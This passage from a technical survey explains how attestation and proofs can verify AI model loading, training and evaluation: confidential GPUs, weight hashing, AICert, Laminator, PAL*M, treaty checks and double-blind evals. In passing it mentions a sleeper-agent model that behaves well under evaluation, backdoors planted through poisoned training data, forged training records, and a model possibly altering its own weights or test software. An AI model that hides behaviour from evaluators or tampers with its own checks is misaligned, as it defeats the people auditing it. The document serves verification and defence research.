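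Software that sends many small commands therefore slows down most, but engineers can change it to reduce the loss. When Asad and Grunseid's test program recorded all the commands for one token and sent them together, the slowdown fell from 141% to 4%. On the B300, switching off one scheduling feature in a common serving program recovered 57% of the lost speed. The very low figures are plausible for tuned software, but a hospital's supplier who installs a standard package should expect results closer to those on the H100, or worse. Faster chips can make the relative loss larger because they speed up the computation but not the encrypted link. The same software lost about 10% of its speed on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on the B300.

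Asad and Grunseid did not time attestation. In Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype, producing the TDX quote and the GPU token took about one second.

### Several GPUs at once

Many large models do not fit on one GPU. NVIDIA's design for Hopper machines assigned all the connected GPUs in a server to a single customer and treated the links between them as private. Blackwell GPUs can encrypt those links, so several customers can share a server, each with a fixed group of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

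By mid-2026, confidential computing across multiple GPUs worked in practice. Asad and Grunseid served and trained models on eight B200 GPUs in confidential mode. On a B300 server, Yin and Wang ran two customers' virtual machines side by side with two GPUs each, and data moved between a customer's GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. They also started four-GPU groups that passed attestation, but a software bug kept them from testing computation on eight GPUs.

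Attestation lets a customer check the virtual machine, each GPU's report and the apparent health of the links. But a host program called Fabric Manager assigns GPUs to groups and sets the routes in the switches between them. Yin and Wang point out that no attestation covers this program, its configuration or the routes, so the customer has to trust the host for them. They suggest moving Fabric Manager into an attestable virtual machine. Neither pair measured models spread over several servers.

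### Getting the weights into the evidence

The 64 records in an H100's report do not include the model, so the GPU would return the same hashes whether it held the tested diagnostic network or a cheaper one. The virtual machine's launch measurement normally leaves out the weights too, unless the supplier has placed them on a measured disk.

Other software must therefore hash the model file and record the result where the processor will sign it. On TDX, a program can extend a run-time register with H(*W*), the hash of the weights, or add it to the report data:

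report data = H(*n* || *R* || H(*W*))

As with any value that a program submits, the verifier relies on the program's code, in this case to hash the same copy of the weights that it will use. If the program reads the file from disk twice, once to hash it and once to load it, it has the same flaw as one of the bootloaders that Kauer examined. The safe order is to read the file into the virtual machine's protected memory, hash it there, and send that copy to the GPU over the encrypted link. Changes to the weights after loading are a separate problem.

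Hashing takes time in proportion to the file's size. Chantasantitam and colleagues' prototype needed about 27 seconds of measurement for a 15-gigabyte model, or 0.55 gigabytes per second. At that speed, a 100-gigabyte model takes

100 / 0.55 ≈ 180 seconds

or three minutes. Whether this matters depends on how often it happens. For a single question, the prototype's evidence tripled the total time, from 14.5 to 43.3 seconds. For a session of 50 questions, it added 29 seconds to 227. A server that loads a model once and runs for weeks would hardly notice the delay, but one that switches models every few minutes would.

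### Hashing on the GPU

In October 2025 two Intel researchers proposed moving the work to the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, start from the fact that an ordinary file hash is sequential, since each block needs the result of the one before. They split the model into chunks, which the GPU can hash in parallel, and combine the results in a Merkle tree. For four chunks with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄, the tree's root is

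root = H(H(*h*₁ || *h*₂) || H(*h*₃ || *h*₄))

If fine-tuning changes only the third chunk, the program recomputes *h*₃ and the two hashes above it and reuses the rest. The root differs from the ordinary hash of the same file, so a developer would have to publish the root as the reference value.

Spoczynski and Melara say that the GPU cuts the time to check a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they report no timings. The processor may also be faster than they suggest. They estimate that it would take 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 gigabytes each, which is only 36 to 72 seconds per 100 gigabytes. Copying the data to the GPU also takes time, about nine seconds for 100 gigabytes at the 11 gigabytes per second that Yin and Wang measured for a single connection.

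They also argue that hashing on the GPU closes the gap between checking and use, during which an attacker could change the weights on their way from processor to GPU. This is an advantage on an ordinary GPU, but on a confidential GPU the link already detects such changes. Their sample code does not close the gap, because it reads the file once to hash it on the GPU and then reads it from disk again to load the model.

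Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation as a future capability that depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which is meant to extend a virtual machine's protected area to attached devices. Until then, ordinary software reports the hash that the GPU computed, and the verifier has to trust that software.

### A signed file and an attested load

Developers can also sign their models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a specification for this called OpenSSF Model Signing. In simplified form, the developer publishes

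σ = Sign(*sk*_developer, H(*W*))

and anyone with a copy of the file can check that it is the one the developer signed. The signature says nothing about any server, and it would remain valid if the company answered the hospital with a smaller network.

An attested load is a processor's signature over a measured program and the hash that the program reported. It shows that a file with that hash was read into a known environment, if the program works as described. It doesn't show who made the file or whether anyone tested it. The hospital needs both signatures and must check that H(*W*) is the same in each.

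The measured program could do part of this work by refusing to load any model that the developer hasn't signed. The hospital could still receive answers from an older signed version that did worse on the test. Accepting a program by its signer instead of its exact hash has the same drawback.

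## Attesting how a model was trained, from 2021

An attested load shows which weight file a server read, but the hospital also needs to know how that file was produced. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) explains that a reviewer can read a program's source code but cannot tell from a model's billions of weights what data it was trained on or whether it has hidden behaviour. The paper mentions a "sleeper agent" that researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained to behave well under evaluation and switch to harmful behaviour later.

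A sceptic can check ordinary software by compiling the published source and comparing hashes. This seldom works for training, because GPUs add numbers in parallel, in an order that varies, and rounding makes the result depend on the order. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Such differences build up over thousands of steps, so two runs with the same code and data usually end with different weights and unrelated hashes. Retraining a large model to check it would also cost as much as the original training.

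Researchers have tried two ways around this that need no special hardware. One reruns samples of the training, and the other proves mathematically that the arithmetic was done correctly.

### Repeating part of the run

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning. The developer saves the weights at intervals during training and records which data each stretch used. A verifier picks a stretch, loads the weights saved at its start, repeats the training steps and checks that

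distance(*W*′, *W*) ≤ δ

where *W*′ is the verifier's result, *W* is the next set of weights in the developer's record, and δ is a tolerance for rounding differences. Someone who had merely stolen the final weights would have no history to show. Jia and colleagues expected that inventing one would take about as much computing as training a model.

Zhang and colleagues refuted that assumption in 2022. A forger can make up a series of intermediate weights, then alter the training examples slightly so that training on them leads from each set of weights to within δ of the next. This takes much less work than real training. Fang and colleagues published further attacks in 2023, and in *LAMINATOR* (2024), Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues concluded that a cheat can easily evade the scheme. The weak point is the tolerance δ, which honest developers need because their hardware rounds inconsistently.

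A verifier that checks only samples can also miss a forged record. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) lists "glue-ing" among the known attacks, in which a developer joins parts of two genuine runs and presents them as one. If the record has 1,000 stretches and only the one containing the join is false, a verifier that repeats 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. The verifier could choose the stretches in which the weights changed most, but a forger who knows that rule can add honest stretches with even larger changes. Requiring random starting weights and a random data order rules out some forgeries. Ruiloba Portilla calls these defences heuristic, so there may be attacks that nobody has thought of.

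### Proving the arithmetic

A developer can publish hashes of the data, code and weights, along with a zero-knowledge proof that training with that code on that data produced those weights. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or the data. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) estimated this amount for the largest models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) collects recent results and argues that it can fall sharply.

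| What the proof covers | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training a logistic regression, a very simple model | 518 to 4,200 times the training time | Chantasantitam and colleagues, citing Garg and colleagues (2023) |
| One pass of logistic regression over 262,144 records | 72 seconds, including the training | Duddu and colleagues |
| One training step of VGG11, an image-recognition network | About 15 minutes | Chantasantitam and colleagues |
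| One fine-tuning step of a language model with 13 billion parameters | About 250 seconds | Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues |
| Training a model at the frontier (estimate) | About 500,000 times the normal work | Baker and colleagues, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report |

The 13-billion-parameter result used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. A fine-tuning run has many steps.

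These systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU ran, because they convert the model's numbers into a form of exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas the GPU used rounded floating-point numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the floating-point operations directly, and to check only samples of them to save work. At every step, the developer would publish Merkle roots of selected intermediate results. An auditor would later pick a step and some entries at random, and the developer would prove that those entries are correct.

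The auditor would check 4,605 entries of a matrix product. If a fraction *p* of the entries is wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

(1 − *p*)^4605

For *p* = 1%, this is about 10^−20. But if one entry in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor misses the error 63% of the time. Sampling on this scale works well for exposing a developer who invented whole computations, but much less well for finding small alterations.

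Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the developer's extra cost at 2–10% of the training budget, but they haven't measured it on a large run. Most of it comes from forcing GPUs to add in a fixed order, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. Their design doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, or training by reinforcement learning, though both are common in today's strongest models. They consider a proof of backpropagation, the calculation used to determine how to adjust each weight, the riskiest step, and say nobody has produced one above a million parameters. That seems to conflict with the 13-billion-parameter result they cite, unless they mean a proof in floating-point arithmetic.

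### AICert puts a training run into a TPM's registers

Attestation is much cheaper, because the verifier relies on measured training software to report what it did and nobody has to prove the arithmetic. In July 2024 the security start-up Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, released AICert. This open-source proof of concept extended the TPM's measured boot to fine-tuning. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* and Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* together describe the following steps:

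1. The developer writes a configuration file that names the base model, the data and the training settings, then runs a single command.
2. AICert rents a virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud and starts it from a fixed disk image. The boot fills the lower registers in the usual way.
3. AICert's server program hashes its own certificate into register 15.
4. It downloads the base model and the other inputs and hashes them into register 14.
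5. It fine-tunes the model with Axolotl, an open-source training program. According to Mithril Security, the container that runs Axolotl has no outside connection during this step, so it cannot fetch anything that AICert has not hashed.
6. It hashes the resulting weights into register 8.
7. It requests a quote over all the registers and returns it to the developer as a certificate.

One signature covers registers 14 and 8, so a developer cannot take the inputs from one certificate and the weights from another. The TPM does not record that the weights came from the inputs, or even which register changed first. The verifier infers both from the lower registers, which identify a server program that hashes the inputs, trains on them and then hashes the result. Mithril Security's documentation numbers the registers inconsistently, as another sentence puts the inputs and weights in the last two.

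AICert's verification tool compares the boot registers with known values. It has no reference values for registers 8, 14 and 15, so users must compare those hashes themselves. Mithril Security tells them to use SHA-256 for code from GitHub and SHA-1 for other input files. SHA-1 is a poor choice here, because a developer who wrote the data file could in principle prepare two versions with the same hash, train on one and show users the other.

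The certificate also records how much computation the fine-tuning took, as counted by the training library. Mithril Security considers this count more accurate than multiplying the GPU's top speed by the running time, which gives only an upper bound. But a verifier enforcing a limit on computation may prefer the upper bound, because it does not depend on the library counting everything.

With AICert, users don't have to take the developer's word for how a model was trained, but they do have to trust other parties. The TPM is virtual and run by the cloud company, which Mithril Security lists as trusted. Users also rely on AICert's disk image, server and verification tool, which they can inspect. The quote contains no report from the GPU. Aguirre and Millet planned to add Azure's confidential GPUs next.

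### "Did not introduce any backdoors"

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers. Aguirre and Millet wrote that with AICert, a verifier can attest that the fine-tuning kept to the expected amount of computing, used no copyrighted data and "did not introduce any backdoors". But on the same page they acknowledged that the project had not yet addressed the detection of poisoned models and datasets. Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!* says that AICert does not audit the code or the data for threats, and that users or the wider community have to do so.

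The claim about computing has some support, since the certificate contains a number. The copyright claim could hold for the fine-tuning data if somebody obtains the files, confirms their hashes and searches them. In *AICert v1.0*, Millet makes the broader claim that providers can now prove their model was not trained on copyrighted, biased or non-consensual personal data. The certificate cannot support this, because its only record of the base model is a hash, and nobody attested how that model was trained.

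The backdoor claim has the least support. A developer can add a few hundred poisoned examples to the data, and AICert will hash them correctly, train on them and issue a valid certificate. Reading the data may not reveal them, since they can look harmless. Nobody measured whether the model had a backdoor, so the web page extends its claims beyond what was measured.

AICert could still help with the danger that led Mithril Security to build it. In 2023 the company altered an open model, GPT-J-6B, to spread misinformation and uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Standard tests did not expose the change. If the honest publisher had issued a certificate, users could have seen that it did not contain the altered file's hash. A certificate also keeps a developer from later changing its account of how a model was trained. If researchers discover that a dataset was poisoned, they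 can identify which certified models used it.

AICert was not yet ready for even this modest use. It covered only fine-tuning, no outside party had audited it, and Mithril Security told people not to use it in production.

### Laminator and property cards

Developers often publish a model card, a short document about a model's training, intended use and test results. A datasheet is a similar document about a dataset. Readers have to trust that both are accurate. Duddu and colleagues added the inference card, which describes a single answer, and called all three documents "property cards". Their system, Laminator, supports entries in these cards with signed evidence from an SGX enclave.

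Laminator applies to models the idea of property attestation that Sadeghi and Stüble had proposed for computers in 2004. They relied on a certifier to decide whether a configuration had a property. In Laminator, a measured Python program called a measurer computes the property, and a certifier is needed only for questions that no program can settle, such as where the data came from. For a dataset *D* with a property *P*, and for a training run, the enclaves sign:

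dataset evidence = Sign(*P*, H(*D*))

training evidence = Sign(H(*W*), H(architecture), H(*D*), H(settings))

Both pieces of evidence include the dataset's hash, H(*D*), so a verifier can combine them. Suppose one enclave reports that women make up 48% of the hospital supplier's dataset, and another reports that it trained the weights *W* on a dataset with the same hash. The hospital then knows that 48% of the people in the training data for *W* are women, without seeing any patient's record. Other enclaves attest the model's test scores and individual answers.

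Duddu and colleagues state that Laminator can attest any property that a Python program can compute. A supplier could therefore address the hospital's worry about test cases in the training data. A measurer would load both sets, count the records they share and sign the count together with the hashes of both sets. A count of zero would rule out exact copies, but not cropped or recompressed versions of the same scans unless the program looked for those too.

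The signature on "48%" is only as trustworthy as the program that reported the number. The verifier therefore keeps a list of approved enclave measurements and the properties each can be used to attest, and someone it trusts has to read each program before adding it. Duddu and colleagues hard-coded this list in their prototype's verifier. They caution similarly about differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. Attestation can confirm that the developer used the method's code but not that the code implements the method correctly.

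Attestation adds very little time to training. In an early version, which Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues presented in the 2024 poster *ML Property Attestation using TEEs*, training took 514 seconds and producing the proof took 0.005 seconds. In the full paper, hashing and signing added at most 0.32% to a training run. That percentage is based on runs inside an enclave, so it leaves out any slowdown that SGX itself causes. Laminator had no GPU, and its largest text model took 59 hours to train, though it had about 2 million parameters and language models have billions.

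### Hashing a dataset in random order

Laminator hashes each input file while reading it into protected memory. Training data for a language model can be too large to fit there. The Pile, a common collection, takes up more than 800 gigabytes. Training software therefore leaves the data on disk and fetches records as it needs them, usually in random order. The untrusted host controls the disk, so it could wait until the enclave has hashed the dataset and then supply different records for training.

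PAL\*M, the framework from Chantasantitam and colleagues that combines TDX and GPU evidence, hashes each record at the moment training reads it. An ordinary running hash, such as a TPM register, would give a different result for every order. PAL\*M instead uses a multiset hash, which depends on which items went in and how often, but not on their order:

MSH(*M*) = ∏ *h*(*b*)^(*M*_*b*)

Here *h* turns a record *b* into a number, *M*_*b* is the number of times *b* occurs, and the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, which means keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. The product is the same in any order. PAL\*M joins each record to its position in the dataset before hashing it, so the host cannot answer a request for record 3 with record 1.

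Take three records and the prime 101. Suppose that the records, joined to their positions, hash to 5, 7 and 12.

| What the host's disk supplies | Product | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1, 2, 3 | 5 × 7 × 12 = 420 | 16 |
| Records 3, 1, 2, as requested | 12 × 5 × 7 = 420 | 16 |
| An altered record 2, which hashes to 9 | 5 × 9 × 12 = 540 | 35 |
| Record 1 in place of record 3, which hashes to 40 | 5 × 7 × 40 = 1,400 | 87 |
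| Records 1 and 2 exchanged, which hash to 20 and 31 | 20 × 31 × 12 = 7,440 | 67 |

Without the positions, the last row would again give 16. A forger could easily find a record that brings this toy hash back to 16, so the real system uses a 2,048-bit prime.

The verifier needs 16 as its reference value, but publishers normally provide an ordinary file hash. PAL\*M can compute both hashes from the same data and attest that they belong together. This took 337.5 seconds for one hundredth of BookCorpus, a large collection of books, so the whole collection would take about nine hours, but the developer has to do it only once per dataset. The method requires training to read every record exactly once. For runs that use only part of a dataset, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree.

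The multiset hash also does not capture the order in which training read the records, although order can affect a model. The verifier has to trust that the measured training program chose the order fairly.

### What PAL\*M costs and leaves out

The prototype ran on a TDX virtual machine with one H100. Hashing took about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record regardless of the task, so the percentage overhead was highest for tasks that do little with each record. The table gives the extra time as a percentage of the time the same task took on the same machine without PAL\*M's measurements.

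| Task | Dataset in protected memory | Dataset on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.01% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning three models (4 to 8 billion parameters) | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.1% |
| Running a standard test on the three models | 0.9–2.6% | 8–13% |
| Preparing a dataset for training | 0.4% | 60% |
| Computing statistics about a dataset | 0.02% | 74% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as under 11% for common operations, but their own results include 11.2% for one test and 11.4% for a chat session. They also divide the extra time by the total time with PAL\*M, which makes their percentages smaller than those in the table. The overhead for training and fine-tuning is low by either method. Preparing a dataset has a high overhead, but one attestation covers every later use of the data.

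PAL\*M's threat model excludes side channels (leaks through signals such as timing or power use), physical attacks on the hardware, and denial of service. PAL\*M also assumes that the model fits in one GPU's memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues expect that machines training together could each hash a share of the data and multiply the results, but they leave proofs of distributed training to future work. PAL\*M therefore suits a supplier that fine-tunes a diagnostic model on one GPU. It is still far from covering the training of the largest models, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on 16,384 H100s.

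### Evidence for regulators and treaties

Governments want to know about those largest runs. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set its threshold at 10^26. Both relied on developers to report their own figures.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check such figures. AI chips would occasionally save a trace of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records of the training. Inspectors would then examine a sample of chips and check that the traces matched the records. Governments would also keep track of the chips so that nobody could assemble a large cluster in secret.

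Baker and colleagues drew on published work and 18 interviews with experts to develop this into a framework for treaties. They distinguish declared uses of computing, which a state reports, from undeclared ones, and divide each into two tasks.

| Task | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Show that declared models and outputs arose as claimed | Signed records from chips; repeated samples of training | Unsolved technical problems; chip suppliers that a rival does not trust |
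| Show that declared models have the required properties | Tests on computers that both sides have secured | Quality of the tests |
| Account for all computing in known data centres | Chip logs, devices that copy network traffic, power sensors | Margins of error; faked signals |
| Show that there are no hidden data centres | Tracking of chips, inspections, whistleblowers, intelligence | Well-concealed or scattered sites |

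AICert and PAL\*M work on the first two tasks, but their threat models are too weak for a treaty. AICert requires trust in the cloud company, and PAL\*M does not cover physical attacks. A state that wants to cheat may control the cloud company and can open every server. The other state must also trust the chip makers' keys, and the makers of the leading chips are in a handful of countries. Baker and colleagues therefore want public security designs and ways to check that a finished chip matches its design.

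Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that new chips for verification would take six to ten years. Their alternative still requires some hardware, because the developer produces all the published hashes and could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. A device that the auditor installs would record traffic between servers, and the developer's proofs would have to agree with it. For limits on computing, each proof would also carry a running total:

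*F*(*t*) = *F*(*t* − 1) + operations in step *t*, with *F*(*t*) ≤ *F*_max

A run that passed its declared limit could no longer produce valid proofs. The count covers only one declared run, so unless the rules require random starting weights, a developer could stop near the limit and start a new count from the weights already trained.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify an agreement with confidence, but cheats could probably get around the chip-based and device-based methods until research advances. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, likewise found that many of the ideal methods were not yet feasible. They argue that physical inspections of data centres can often replace these methods, so governments willing to admit inspectors could agree a treaty before the technology is ready.

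### Training that nobody declared

Attestation produces evidence that a particular training run took place, so it cannot by itself show that a state has obeyed a treaty that limits or bans certain runs. However many valid records the state hands over, its other machines may still have trained a forbidden model.

If AICert's measured software hashes every input and then trains without a network connection, a verifier can conclude that no other data entered that run. To account for everything a chip did, the verifier would need a log that the chip's owner can't switch off. Current hardware signs reports on request. An owner can turn off an H100's confidential mode, train for a month and produce no evidence, and a remote verifier couldn't distinguish that month from one in which the chip was idle.

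Power sensors and network devices could help to fill such gaps in a known data centre, but even a small percentage error can leave a lot of computation unexplained. For example, 16,384 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 operations per second would perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a year. A 10% uncertainty in the inspectors' accounts would leave about 2 × 10^25 operations unexplained, twice the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

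Inspectors cannot check signatures or read sensors at a data centre they do not know about. Tracking chips from the factory would help with new ones, though Ruiloba Portilla notes that it is hard to do retroactively for those already sold. Satellites can miss underground or disguised sites, and inspectors have to know where to look. For this reason, three of Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Chips that block forbidden work would make a hidden cluster useless for it, but they would have to resist tampering by their owners, and inspectors would have to find every factory able to make unrestricted chips. Such chips would also give great power to whoever controls the restrictions.

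A developer could also train a large model in secret, use it to write training data, and then train a smaller model on that data with full attestation. The data's hash would be correct and the operation count would be within the limit, but neither would reveal the secret run.

The hospital's supplier could do something similar without hiding a data centre, by training a base model on the test scans and then fine-tuning it on clean data under attestation. A measurer that compared the fine-tuning data with the test would correctly report that they share no scans. To rule this out, the hospital would need evidence covering all of the model's training, starting from random weights. If another model produced any of the training data, the hospital would also need evidence about how that model was trained.

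## Attesting that a model was evaluated, from 2023

Evidence about training shows the hospital where a weight file came from. The hospital also needs to know whether the published score came from running the named test on that file. But the developer will not hand over its weights, and the auditor will not reveal its questions, because the developer could then train on them. If the auditor sends the questions through the developer's ordinary online service, the developer receives them in plain text. A contract can forbid the developer to keep them, but they may still end up in later training data by accident.

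Leading AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access, but the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests that access doesn't settle what the public can conclude. Ideally, the public would get a score that neither the developer nor the auditor could fake.

With a TEE, both sides can send their secrets to a measured program that runs the test and releases only the result. In 2023, OpenMined, which develops the privacy software PySyft, wrote about auditing other people's models this way. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a small trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked a valuable secret.

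### Three protocols and a public log

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller scheme that also lets users check that their answers come from the audited model. Its three protocols run in separate enclaves. Each enclave starts from a published disk image and, as in Knauth and colleagues' design, attests a public key, which the other parties use to encrypt their files. Let *W* be the full weights, *W*_q a compressed version and *T* the test's code and questions.

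1. Preparation. The developer sends *W*. The enclave stores each weight at lower precision, which researchers call quantization, and returns *W*_q in encrypted form. It hashes both versions and attests that one came from the other.
2. Audit. The developer sends *W*_q and the auditor sends *T*. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can tamper with the hashes. It publishes one overall score and shuts down.
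3. Inference. A new enclave fetches the earlier attestations, loads the developer's model and stops if the hash is wrong. The user sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with fresh evidence.

| Protocol | Values the evidence ties together | What the user compares |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | H(*W*), H(*W*_q) | H(*W*_q) with the value in the audit |
| Audit | H(*W*_q), H(*T*), score | H(*T*) with the test that auditor and regulator agreed |
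| Inference | H(*W*), prompt, answer, score | H(*W*) with the value in the preparation, and the score with the audit's |

The protocols share a transparency log, a public record that anyone can read and nobody can edit without detection. Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree, which lets the operator prove that an entry is present and that no earlier entry has changed. Independent witnesses also have to compare copies, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

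Schnabl and colleagues write that the audit's attestation covers the score, but their pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the score beside them. If an implementation followed the pseudocode, someone relaying the enclave's messages could change the score without invalidating the signature. An implementation therefore must sign the score along with the hashes.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) groups this scheme with Laminator and PAL\*M, which can also attest test results. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no attested inference in the public interfaces of Google, Anthropic or OpenAI.

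### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the open model Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, in an AWS Nitro Enclave with four processor cores. They used 500 prompts from each of the benchmarks MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summarization) and ToxicChat (which includes attempts to provoke toxic replies). For comparison, they ran the compressed model without an enclave and the 16-bit model on a GPU.

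| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers (MMLU) | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies (ToxicChat) | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

They give the cost of the prototype as 21.7 times that of GPU inference. Their prices imply a higher figure:

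5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

The ratio of 21.7 matches the four cores without an enclave (2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7). The enclave multiplies that cost by another 2.2, mainly because it requires renting a larger machine.

Most of the slowdown comes from running without a GPU. The enclave itself reduced speed by only about 10% on the same number of cores. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to take perhaps five times as long as ordinary inference. That estimate now looks pessimistic, because Wang and colleagues measured a much smaller slowdown on an H100.

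### The compressed model and the full one

The scheme allows the audit to run on the compressed model, *W*_q, while users receive answers from the full model, *W*. Schnabl and colleagues say that the preparation evidence lets a developer convince others that this audit is "a valid approximation". However, the signature shows only that a known program turned *W* into *W*_q. The preparation step did not include any measurement of whether the two models behave alike.

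Suppose a tiny diagnostic model multiplies four features of a scan by the weights 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds 1.2. Rounding the weights to whole numbers gives 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| Features of the scan | Full model | Compressed model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.9, no alarm | 1, no alarm |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, alarm | 1, no alarm |

A test made up of scans like the first would give both models the same score. Real compression is much gentler than this, but a dishonest developer who knows the method could look for weights whose bad behaviour disappears when the enclave rounds them.

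The prototype's results don't establish how large the difference is in practice. The 16-bit model scored 7.5 percentage points higher on MMLU than the compressed model in the enclave, but it also ran with a different context size, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Chance also accounts for some of the gap, since the compressed model's three runs differ by up to four points. On ToxicChat, the compressed model gave 12 toxic replies in the enclave and the 16-bit model gave 13. These totals are close, but the two models may have given toxic replies to different prompts.

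The developer can avoid the problem by serving the compressed model, because users then check one hash and nobody has to show that two models behave alike. The developer can also have the full model audited on confidential GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expected that models too large for one GPU would still need a preparation step, but confidential computing now works across several GPUs, which makes it harder to justify auditing a compressed model instead of the full one.

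### A secret test on a secret model

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test a proprietary model with prompts the company could not see. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran uncompressed on an H100 attached to a TDX virtual machine in Google's cloud. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the research institute AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from the AI benchmarking group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. The MLCommons prompts, which no model had processed before, covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.

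Each side's code can be as secret as the model and the prompts, but the other side still needs to know that the code will not leak its files. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, no code runs until both sides approve it. Either side may hide parts of its code, but software in the enclave checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data outside.

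The pilot fell short of this procedure. Gemini's software relied on proprietary functions that the engineers considered too hard to replace, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or check all of it against a list. AVERI accepted these limits. Outsiders could not rebuild the operating system image bit for bit, because the build takes private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report, so a verifier who distrusts the developer still has to rely on the developer's parent company for the evidence.

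Trask and colleagues add that AVERI's staff evaluated the outputs. Attestation can support the claim that Gemini produced those outputs, but readers have to trust AVERI's evaluation of them. The paper reports no scores and describes no public log, so the pilot protected both sides' secrets but gave the public no result to verify.

The paper also speculates that if a model altered its weights or its test software, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. A launch measurement cannot detect such changes, because the processor takes it only when the enclave starts.

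### An attestation treated as a proof

AVERI's difficulty is common, because verifiers often need to reach a conclusion about files and code they are not allowed to see. *Confidential Computing Proofs* (Russinovich, Fournet and colleagues, 2024) compares attestation with zero-knowledge proofs, which solve this problem mathematically. All six authors work at Microsoft, which sells confidential computing.

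They start with a property φ(*x*, *w*), where *x* is public and *w* is private. A program in a TEE reads both, computes φ and requests an attestation only if the property holds. The attestation covers the program and *x* but reveals nothing else about *w*. For an audit,

*x* = (H(*W*_q), H(*T*), score)  and  *w* = (*W*_q, *T*)

and φ holds if the private files have those hashes and running the test on the model gives that score. Besides the usual check that the report comes from trusted hardware, the verifier confirms that the measured program correctly computes φ and that the report contains the right *x*.

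Zero-knowledge proofs add as much overhead to evaluation as they do to training, while Russinovich and colleagues put the overhead of recent TEEs below 10%. If a cosmic ray flips a bit undetected, a zero-knowledge proof fails to verify, whereas a TEE may sign a wrong result. An audit requires accepting secrets from two parties who distrust each other. A TEE can do this, but one party normally has to see all the private inputs to construct a zero-knowledge proof.

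Russinovich and colleagues concede that "evidence" may be a more accurate word than "proof". The difference matters for language models because the paper's basic definition assumes a program that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models usually generate text partly at random. An attested audit of a language model shows that one run produced the score, but another run might produce a different one.

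### From source code to verdict

To check that a program computes φ correctly, somebody has to read its source code and then confirm that the measured program came from that source. Reproducible builds make this possible, but they take years of work on large projects. In *Attestable Builds*, Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025) propose compiling the program in a TEE instead:

1. An enclave starts from a public image and opens a sandbox inside itself.
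2. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions, and reports their hash to a small program outside the sandbox. That program accepts this hash only once.
3. The sandbox builds the software. From then on nobody trusts the sandbox, because the build instructions may contain malicious code.
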